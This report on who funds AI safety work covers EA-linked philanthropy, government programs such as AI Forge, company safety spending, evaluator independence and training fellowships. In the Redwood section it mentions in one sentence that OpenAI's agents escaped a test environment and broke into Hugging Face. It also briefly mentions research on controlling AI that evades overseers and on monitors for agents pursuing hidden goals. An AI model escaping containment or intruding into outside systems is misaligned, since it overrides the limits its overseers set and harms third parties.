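Transformer reported that US federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research. The best evidence that this is changing is AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability (understanding how AI models work internally), keeping AI systems under control, and making them robust against attack. It began taking proposals in 2026. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with the center now called CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

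DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many important problems remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications, a reason for funding research that AI safety philanthropists would recognize. But DARPA has national security problems in mind. NSF's *AI Forge* presents the research as a way to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and the sponsors include the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command. Some people in the AI safety field would welcome more reliable military AI, while others would see faster adoption as part of the danger.

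The program's second round of topics is closer to the field's traditional concerns. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists controlling AI systems that do research on their own and checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. An alignment researcher could propose much the same project to DARPA as to Coefficient.

The awards are large for a university laboratory. First-round projects lasted twelve months and could cost up to $1.5 million each, including labor and overhead but not computing, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. GovSignals, which runs the program's website, expects a new call about every six months. At that rate, ten awards per round would cost up to $30 million a year before computing, three times CAISSI's entire budget. Whether AI Forge becomes a major funder will depend on how many awards it makes. Its website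 listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

Even a large AI Forge program would not directly replace EA-linked grants to nonprofits, because only US universities and military academies can apply. An organization such as Redwood Research could take part as a university's subcontractor with the administrators' approval, but it could not lead a project or ask for general support. Lead researchers must also be US citizens or permanent residents. The program could make academic safety research much less dependent on EA donors while leaving independent research groups and foreigners working in the United States on temporary visas about as dependent as before.

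Eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies also helped to define the challenges, according to a letter from the program manager, Matthew Marge. Someone reposted the letter on LessWrong as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, to "help spread the word." The post suggests that outside funders still look for researchers in the older networks, but it is weak evidence because DARPA also required each university's senior management to approve its response.

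### Computing power as a donation

Nvidia's commitment of $250 million to British research is larger than most philanthropic grants in the field, but it consists of computing power and will not pay any researcher's salary. Researchers will get $50 million worth of computing a year through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), in Imperial College London's student newspaper. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the support as "capacity rather than grant payments." The main beneficiaries will be academic groups studying the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

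Free computing could greatly help a university laboratory that has plenty of staff but too few chips, while a laboratory with no money for staff couldn't use it until someone, perhaps the university, the government or an EA-linked donor, paid for researchers. Free computing could therefore increase the demand for EA money in some places, because it would make each additional researcher more productive.

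The gift may cost the donors considerably less than $250 million, because that figure is Nvidia's valuation of the computing, and a company's price for its own product normally includes a profit margin. The same is true of the credits worth up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory. At face value, those credits are worth up to twice the £100 million that the government itself is spending on the laboratory. Recipients save the full price only if they would otherwise have bought all the computing.

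### Adding the new money to the total

The table gives each source in dollars a year where that is possible.

| Source | What it mainly pays for | Announced amount | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing, in-house research and policy advice | £240m, then £120m more | $121m–$161m |
| CAISSI | Testing and standards | $10m a year | $10m |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research and testing | C$50m over five years | $7m |
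| Nvidia | Computing for British researchers | $250m over five years | $50m |
| Alignment Project | Research grants | Over £27m | Left out to avoid double counting |
| AI Forge | University research in the US | Up to $1.5m a project | Depends on the number of awards |
| Thirteen philanthropic funders | Mostly grants | | $566m in 2025, $1,852m expected in 2026 |

The first four rows total $188 million to $228 million a year. Adding that to the philanthropic total for 2026 lowers the strict EA share from 70 percent to 63 or 64 percent. Twenty AI Forge awards a year at the maximum price would lower it by less than another percentage point.

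EA-linked donors, not governments, therefore remain the main source of money for the field outside the companies. Coefficient alone expects to spend at least six times as much on AI in 2026 as the British institute. Governments may even be falling further behind, since philanthropy is set to more than triple in a year while CAISI struggles on $10 million.

Spending in one row of the table is also a poor substitute for spending in another. The British institute can have its staff test a model before release, and a company may give a government access that it would refuse a nonprofit and that a foundation could not easily buy. A government laboratory is unlikely to pay for a campaign against its own government's AI policy. The institutes have reduced the field's dependence on EA mainly by creating new jobs and functions, and much less by taking over costs that EA donors were paying.

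### What companies may spend on their own teams

AI companies employ people to align their models, test them for dangerous abilities and stop users from misusing them. The companies have never needed EA donors to pay these salaries. If they spend enough on this work, they are already the field's largest source of funding, and philanthropy funds only a small part of it.

Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate how much they spend on safety, partly because it is unclear which work counts. Teaching a model to follow instructions is alignment research, but it also improves the product. Protecting a model from theft protects the company's property and might also prevent a catastrophe. One company could truthfully report a safety staff of sixty, all working on severe harm, while another could report six hundred by including its security engineers and everyone who handles abusive users.

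With the government money and Nvidia's computing included, company spending on safety of about $530 million to $570 million a year would push the strict EA share below half. That would take roughly 550 safety employees across the industry if each cost $1 million a year in pay, stock and computing, or 1,100 if each cost $500,000. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 staff, so it would come close to the lower number if one in ten of them worked on safety. Both the cost and the proportion are assumptions, but neither is unreasonably high for a company whose early employees came largely from the AI safety community.

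At $1 million per person, six large AI companies would overtake Coefficient's $1 billion if they employed an average of 167 safety staff each, or about 1,000 in total. They quite likely already spend more than Coefficient, at least if the count includes engineers who train models to behave well. Computing costs make this even more likely, because safety experiments on a company's best model use the same expensive chips as its other work.

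Companies would keep paying for safety research if the EA movement disbanded, but their executives decide what the money buys. They can close a safety team or assign it to the next product, and may not want it to publish embarrassing results. Company salaries, however large in total, therefore cannot replace EA grants as funding for people outside the companies to check their work.

### Whether outside money hires from EA networks

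Joe Carlsmith's move from a philanthropic funder to an AI company in November 2025 shows how EA-linked staff can stay in the field when who pays them changes. Carlsmith had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, since the beginning of 2019. He joined and eventually led a team that investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, especially about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he sums up the hypotheses they examined as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He left for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.

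EA clearly influenced the team's methods. The team wanted to produce something like GiveWell's public assessments of malaria nets, but for AI, so that a skeptical reader could follow the reasoning and find the mistakes. An EA-linked funder paid Carlsmith to think about AI for almost seven years before he moved to Anthropic. His salary now counts as company spending instead of philanthropy, which makes the field look more independent of EA, but he brought the same training and most of the same views with him. His documented tie to EA is his former job, which doesn't show whether he considers himself an effective altruist.

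Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky also works at Anthropic. The two cases fit Holly Elmore's complaint that EA's AI safety work has become a talent program for that company. But both men came from Open Philanthropy, which has unusually close ties to Anthropic, so their moves are weak evidence about hiring at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Governments have recruited people from several backgrounds. The British institute's interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. Neither Beaumont's GCHQ post nor Leung's advisory role is a tie to EA. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, has advised the US government on testing AI models.

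Geoffrey Irving went the other way, from chief scientist of the British institute to leader of Resolution. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is at least one and a half times the institute's original yearly budget, although it may have to last several years. His case shows that a government can train or attract a senior scientist who then gets far more money from an EA-linked funder, so people don't only move from EA-funded work to governments and companies.

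Some staff moves, such as Michael Belinsky's from Schmidt Sciences to the OpenAI Foundation, involve no EA-linked employer. But Ajeya Cotra, a former Coefficient employee, advises Schmidt Sciences, a funder outside EA.

These cases show that money from outside EA sometimes pays people from EA-linked organizations, but not how often. A list of well-known moves includes only some of the people hired from those organizations, and calculating a rate also requires the total number of safety hires. If companies and institutes hired twenty people from EA-linked organizations in a year, those twenty would be 50 percent of forty safety hires but 4 percent of five hundred.

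The list is also far from random. Carlsmith, a well-known writer, published a long essay about his decision, but a software engineer who moves from a bank to a company's safety team has little reason to write one, and nobody is likely to report the move. Senior appointments also get more attention than junior ones, and the most senior people tend to have entered the field when EA donors funded most of it. Both biases make EA-linked hiring look more common than it is. Even if five recruits were chosen at random and three came from EA-linked employers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

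A good study would record the previous employers, fellowships and grants of everyone a company or institute hired for safety work in a given year. It would also need data on who else was available to hire. Suppose half of all experienced safety researchers had once worked for an EA-linked organization. A company that drew half of its experienced recruits from such organizations would have no preference for them, but it would still be relying on people whose early work EA donors had paid for.

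## Who founded and who funds the nonprofits and evaluation organizations

EA-linked donors were the first large funders of at least seven of twelve well-known AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving is clearly still the main funder of two of them, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, and in 2026 it greatly increased its funding for new organizations. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, grew out of EA networks but has found many donors outside them.

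### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that organizations working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. McAleese searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each one worked on safety. The lists include 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations.

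These totals could easily be wrong by a few hundred. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the count missed many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. A researcher at a Cambridge center listed with 25 full-time-equivalent staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. McAleese suspected in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that academic safety work had grown faster than new EA organizations. If so, the count overstates EA's share of the field.

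Many of the jobs on the lists never depended on EA donors. Government bodies, mainly the British institute and the European AI Office, account for 136 FTEs, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta account for another 110. Together they make up 22 percent of the total, even though the lists include only 40 safety staff at Anthropic.

### Twelve organizations and their first funders

The table covers eleven organizations that often come up in arguments about EA's influence, plus the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on AI among other subjects. METR and Apollo Research test AI models, while Redwood Research and FAR.AI do technical safety research. Epoch AI tracks trends in AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study policy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) combines research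 with advocacy, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns and makes grants. Transluce and the company Goodfire build tools for understanding AI models.

"Open" in the strict column means that the answer depends on whether EA-linked donors supply most of the organization's current income.

| Organization | Where founders had worked or studied | First large funder | Largest current funder | Strict | Broad |
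|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI | The Audacious Project | Not established; many donors | Probably no | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Not established | Open | Yes |
| Redwood Research | MIRI | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | Yes | Yes |
| FAR.AI | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy and SFF | Not established | Open | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Universities, including MIT | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | Yes | Yes |
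| GovAI | Yale and Oxford | Open Philanthropy | Not established | Open | Yes |
| CAIS | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund | Not established | Open | Yes |
| CSET | US intelligence research | Open Philanthropy | Not established | Open | Yes |
| FLI | MIT and Skype, among others | Elon Musk | Its 2021 cryptocurrency gift | No | Yes |
| Transluce | Berkeley and MIT | Not established | Not established | Open | Yes |
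| Goodfire | Google DeepMind and a recruitment startup | Venture capital | Venture capital | No | No |
| Institute for Progress | Progressive Policy Institute | Not established; early support from Open Philanthropy | Not established | Open | Yes |

Eleven of the twelve organizations are EA-linked under the broad rule. Under the strict rule, two clearly are, three are not or probably are not, and seven are unresolved, so the count is between two and nine. The range is wide because a donor's early role is much easier to document than its share of this year's budget.

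The evidence is best for Epoch AI, whose *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts, or about 96 percent, starting with just under $2 million in June 2022. These totals exclude donations under $70,000, one grant of unstated size and Epoch's income from contracts, but these would have to be very large to bring Coefficient's share below half.

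METR is harder to classify. Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI, started it in 2022 inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to METR's donor page, its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street. The page also lists Longview's pooled funds, SFF and Astralis, but it gives no amounts, so the strict verdict could change.

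EA-linked money has also supported the research institute RAND, METR's partner on a project called Canary. The Audacious grant paid for their joint work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) explains that METR would test whether AI systems can act autonomously and RAND would concentrate on misuse. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, according to a grant record reproduced by Longterm Wiki (2026).

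People's own statements about EA do little to resolve the open cases. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded CAIS, has credited 80,000 Hours with turning him toward AI safety but denied being an advocate for EA. Barnes has asked for donations on the EA Forum, which shows that she expected to find donors there but doesn't establish that she is an effective altruist.

### How another sample would change the count

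These twelve organizations are not a random sample. They are mostly English-speaking nonprofits that journalists and donors already know, and EA donors were the main source of grants when many of them started. McAleese's lists include all of them except the Institute for Progress, and the other eleven have about 224 FTEs in total, a fifth of the field.

Including the British institute, the European AI Office and Google DeepMind's safety team would lower the EA-linked share, because none of the three is EA-linked under the strict rule. Including recent recipients of Coefficient's start-up grants would raise it. Weighted by staff, the EA-linked share is 16 percent, since Redwood and Epoch had 35 of the 224 FTEs. Counting the open cases as EA-linked raises it to 69 percent.

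The sample is also small. Seven of the twelve organizations had a first large funder that was clearly EA-linked. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be consistent with a true share from about 28 to 85 percent. It is more useful for showing how organizations in this part of the field get started than for estimating that share.

### How a founding network works

EA organizations gave Epoch, Apollo and GovAI legal and administrative support as well as some of their people and money. A new organization needs money before it has results to show, and usually needs a legal entity to receive it. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives donations and handles payroll for a project that isn't yet a charity itself. Rethink Priorities, a research group that came out of EA, was the fiscal sponsor for both Epoch and Apollo. GovAI was for a time part of the charity that also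 housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Shared offices make it easier to find colleagues. METR has worked from Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that also hosts some AI company staff. In London, Catalyze Impact ran a program for eleven young safety organizations in the winter of 2024–25, with help from staff at a shared AI safety office. Donors in Catalyze's network then gave several of the organizations their first funding.

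Funders also pass applicants to one another. BlueDot Impact offers its seed grantees introductions to Coefficient and Longview, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and other platforms, according to Manifund. SFF relies on around 40 people who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. More than 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant, so in practice an applicant almost always needs one from those 40 people before the main round.

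Someone unknown to all of these people has a harder time getting funded. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, describes the established funders as best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and projects already in their networks. Small projects and independent researchers often fall outside these categories. The database's makers had an interest in stressing this gap, but Coefficient's own staff describe a related problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, says that most of the available capital depends on a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects and headhunt founders.

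Many of the same people also advise funders and work for grantees. Ajeya Cotra advises Schmidt Sciences and works at METR, one of its grantees, though these roles don't show that she advised on METR's grant. SFF consults a panel of nine outside organizations, including CAIS and FAR.AI, on disputed grants to other organizations, but says their opinions are not binding. Caleb Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress and moved to Coefficient Giving in July 2026 to oversee its public policy work. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says the funder was an early supporter of the institute.

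Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff are actively involved in, or have close personal ties to, organizations and communities that benefit from its grants. The policy notes that these ties give staff useful knowledge. This is probably true, since a grantmaker who has worked with a founder knows things that an application wouldn't reveal. But the ties also give an advantage to founders whom grantmakers already know, even if every grantmaker is fair.

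### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026 that it was becoming "more proactive in seeding new organizations." It considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist. Project Tailwind, its call for founders, opened on September 9.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of support:

| Level | Amount | Purpose |
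|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organization over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Establish a large organization or expand a proven one |

A founder whose idea is going well after three months may apply for seed money without waiting for the first grant to run out. Individuals without a legal entity can get pre-seed money, but seed grantees need an entity or a fiscal sponsor. Coefficient will consider for-profit companies if they are public-benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose. It also offers to forward other promising pitches to investors who care about safety.

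Tailwind's criteria do not mention EA. Coefficient Giving wants people with experience in machine learning, hardware, auditing or running companies, and especially hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. It also uses talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. Tailwind might therefore produce founders with no history in EA. But an EA opportunities board also listed the call, as *Request for Proposals*, so some of the recruitment still goes through EA channels.

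Coefficient has considerable control over what these founders build. It publishes a list of initiatives it would like to fund and accepts other ideas, but it automatically rejects proposals not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. Founders who want its funding therefore need to share EA's concern with these risks, even if they disagree with EA about everything else.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is an early example of a founder from outside the usual networks. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved $10 million for him 12 days after the first conversation. The institute would count as EA-linked under the strict rule if Coefficient remained its main funder, whatever Tsimerman thinks of the movement.

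### The grants to Resolution and Redwood

Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, began in 2026 with $160 million from Coefficient, more than a quarter of what Manifund's thirteen funders gave in 2025. It tries to develop mathematical theory and rigorous experiments that would justify more confidence that very advanced AI is aligned, and it wants AI systems to do much of this research. Its founders came from the British AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a safety research group, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*.

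Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Some of the base is for Resolution to regrant to other researchers, so a few people outside Coefficient will choose where part of Coefficient's money goes. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient is the only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

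An EA-linked donor could offer Resolution's founders things a government institute apparently could not, including enough money for large amounts of computing and salaries well above nonprofit norms. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. But the founders had government salaries available, so Resolution's origin doesn't show that alignment research would have stopped without EA money.

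Redwood was already operating when it received its largest grants. It helped develop AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade their overseers. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025 and had recommended more than $70 million over a further two years by September 2026. Coefficient cites Redwood and Epoch as grantees that its staff encouraged to propose bigger plans. That is a mild influence on an organization's size, but it doesn't show whether Coefficient influences Redwood's findings.

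The new grants are so large that they would be hard to replace. Redwood's averages at least $35 million a year, more than half of the $66 million that all of Manifund's funders outside the strict EA group gave in 2025. Those funders expect to give $548 million in 2026, which would make replacement easier, but nearly half would come from the OpenAI Foundation. Redwood could hardly switch to that foundation without compromising some of its work, such as investigating OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident with two METR researchers, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

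### Starting with Halcyon, investors or customers

Halcyon Futures is an incubator that also makes grants and investments in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to new nonprofits, and invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies. Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organizations and companies, which have raised $500 million in further funding. Manifund reports these figures but not who supplied the $500 million, so it is unclear whether Halcyon has helped to build a source of funding separate from Coefficient, such as ordinary investors, or has partly given organizations another way to get Coefficient's money.

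Organizations with something to sell can raise venture capital instead of grants. Goodfire raised its first large sums from investors because companies may pay for tools that explain or correct their models' behavior. The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* offers safety startups $100,000 in return for a right to future shares, with the company valued at no more than $10 million when the investment converts. That would be a stake of about 1 percent. The fund also offers weekly office hours with Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator and one of METR's donors.

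Investors expect a return, so their funding suits security software better than research showing that a product should not be released. A company can also change its work to suit its customers. But it can survive losing a philanthropic donor, and no grantmaker has to approve its research plan.

Contracts are a third source of income, and Epoch has many. It has built or run tests of AI models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and advised the European AI Office and a British government department. Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidize its clients, and gives priority to work it can publish with full editorial independence. It does not state what the contracts are worth, but says donors are still its primary support. METR has one small contract, to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

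Apollo has received money from the AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, whose AI Safety Fund awarded it a grant for work on monitors that detect when AI agents are secretly pursuing their own goals. Apollo has also received grants from Jan Beckers's foundation in Berlin, so at least two of its funders have no documented tie to EA.

### What refusing company money does for an evaluator

An evaluator that depends on the company it tests has a reason to be lenient. METR has tried to avoid this by never accepting money from AI companies. When it was raising money in 2025, Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of those companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). METR now refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading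 AI companies, according to its *Why donate?* page.

The rule excludes the newly rich staff of Anthropic, the largest group of potential new donors to AI safety, and leaves METR more reliant on foundations and wealthy people elsewhere. METR also has to compete with the AI companies for researchers. Even so, in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *METR*. A commenter on Barnes's appeal had predicted that the Audacious grant would help METR raise money outside EA, and suggested that effective altruists might therefore do more good by giving to other organizations.

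Refusing payment does not remove all of METR's ties to AI companies. They give it significant amounts of free model use for its evaluations and research, and can withdraw access to their systems. Barnes said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was once an unpaid METR adviser. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page.

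Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to EA. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no money from the companies. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

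*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and METR as a whole would probably have to step aside if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Replacing METR's current donors with one who has no connection to EA or AI would not by itself solve any of these problems.

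Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like" access in October 2026. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can remove non-public information from METR's reports, but METR may disclose the removal and whether the missing information was important to its findings. METR has still disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models it reviewed were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is good evidence that METR can contradict Anthropic, but not that it could stop the company from releasing a model.

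In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so it probably depends less on Anthropic than a small nonprofit with the same contract would.

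### What relying on one donor does

Redwood, Epoch and Resolution avoid depending on the companies mainly because they depend on Coefficient instead. Coefficient does not sell AI models, so it has no commercial reason to want a favorable evaluation. But an organization with a single donor may avoid research that the donor would dislike, and would have to shrink quickly if the donor changed its priorities. Grants lasting two or three years reduce the risk of having to shrink quickly, because they give the organization time to look for other donors. Having several donors reduces both risks, provided they do not all follow the same adviser.

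New money from AI companies' shareholders would bring a different risk. The Next Web argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for examining AI companies would shrink just as the need for it grew. For now this applies more to expected donations than to current ones, because Coefficient's money comes mostly from Facebook shares. But those are technology shares too, and Coefficient's available assets had fallen by half around the time FTX collapsed. Epoch keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that it will then have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. A fall in those stocks would reduce both its savings and the wealth of many potential donors.

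## Training programs and the routes people take into the field

The best-known introductory course in AI safety grew out of an EA student group, and Coefficient Giving funds both that course and MATS, the best-known research fellowship. The course now hardly mentions effective altruism, and more newcomers reach AI safety without encountering EA first. EA therefore influences who enters the field increasingly by funding programs and helping to select people, and less by recruiting people into the movement.

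### From a course to a job

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took an introductory course run by BlueDot Impact and decided to change careers. A grant from Coefficient Giving let her quit, spend a summer preparing and take a master's degree in machine learning in London. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and joined Britain's AI Security Institute, where she tests leading models for signs of misalignment. Coefficient presents her as a success of its grants in *Career development and transition funding*, so her path was probably smoother than most, but the steps are typical: a course, money to retrain, a research placement and a job.

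The order varies. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research during his PhD with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In early 2023 he paused the PhD to join MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. There he worked out a research agenda and met the first staff of Apollo Research, the testing organization he now runs. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) quotes him as saying that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS." Bergal works on Coefficient's capacity-building team, which pays to recruit and train people for the field.

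For most applicants, the hardest step is getting a fellowship. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Even so, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from the technical programs in 2026, and another 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance will probably produce several hundred more. The technical graduates alone are about twice the entire field's staff in 2025, which McAleese counted as roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents. Unless the field grows very fast, many graduates will have to work elsewhere. Organizations are also short of senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they tend to hire people who can already work on their own.

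People can also enter the field through open competitions, fellowships and online courses. Apart Research's *About* page reports more than 8,700 participants in its weekend research competitions, which are open to anyone, and more than 100 people in its fellowship. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, announce a free introduction to AI safety on the online learning platform Coursera. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programs for people outside the usual university and company hiring channels, and finds that most require neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. People can now find a route into the field with a search engine, which would have been much harder when the main entry point was a student club.

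### BlueDot's origins and money

BlueDot Impact's *About us* page traces the organization to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and does not mention EA, but other records link it to EA. Reynolds's participant notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describe BlueDot as a spinout of Effective Altruism Cambridge that worked with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A *Technical AI Safety Reading List* adapted from the original course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, also credits the Cambridge EA group. The team behind that course founded BlueDot in 2022 and announced it on the EA Forum. The team had also run a course on alternative proteins (meat substitutes), another common EA interest.

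Coefficient has funded BlueDot since June 2022. It gave about $389,000 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*, and about $5 million over two years in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* (2024). The 2025 grant of $25.6 million covers three years and can pay for any of BlueDot's work, according to Good Ventures. These three grants total $31 million, or 44 percent of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

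Until recently, BlueDot depended on Coefficient more heavily than that percentage suggests. When BlueDot Impact reported total fundraising of $35 million in mid-2026, Coefficient had supplied about 89 percent of it. Within months BlueDot reported another $36 million, bringing the total to $71 million, but did not name the donors. Some of the new money may be what Coefficient provided along with its career-transition program. If all of it came from Coefficient, the funder's share of the total would be 94 percent. BlueDot was clearly EA-linked under the strict rule when it had raised $35 million, but whether it still is depends on who gave the rest.

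BlueDot Impact had 400 participants on its first AI safety course in 2022 and had trained more than 10,000 people by late 2026. It says that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, more than double McAleese's count of the whole field, so either "impactful roles" include many jobs outside the field as defined here, or the rate applies to a much smaller group than everyone BlueDot has trained. The figure also doesn't show how many graduates would have found the same jobs without the course.

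### Whether the courses still teach EA

Most BlueDot Impact students begin with a free course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Students take the 25-hour course online in groups of about eight. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* page says the course is for newcomers, future safety specialists and experts in other fields, and adds, "We don't care about your CV." The five units cover the race between companies, the causes of AI progress, possible harms, strategies for avoiding them and ways to contribute, and none is about effective altruism or longtermism.

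The readings are more closely connected to EA. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, an independent local version, lists 27 core readings from BlueDot's curriculum. None is about EA, so a student could finish the course without learning what it is. But at least five come from Coefficient, an EA-linked funder, or from people with documented roles in EA organizations. Holden Karnofsky wrote two of them, and Ajeya Cotra and Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote one each. The fifth is Coefficient's list of organizations it would like founders to start through Project Tailwind.

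The original course was also mostly about AI, so BlueDot has not removed a large amount of EA philosophy from it. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes eight weeks of readings, with roughly the first half on the reasons for concern and the second half on technical proposals. EA was more visible in the careers advice and in the group that ran the course. For example, Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* records that the final week of BlueDot's 2023 governance course referred students to 80,000 Hours for advice on China-related careers.

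EA channels still send people to BlueDot. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board advertises one of BlueDot's shorter courses in *The Future of AI Course* and labels it a route to "Direct/increased engagement with EA." BlueDot doesn't promise this in its own description of its courses. The label shows how people in EA see the course, but it is poor evidence of what students get from it.

### MATS and the other fellowships

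MATS has links to EA through both a co-leader's history and its funding. Stanford students started the program while studying full-time, and its original name, SERI MATS, referred to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot, sent one of the organizers a document on how to improve the program, and has co-led it since late 2022. He had earlier helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland, and he ranks it first among the influences on his career. MATS is now one of the biggest grantees of Coefficient's capacity-building team.

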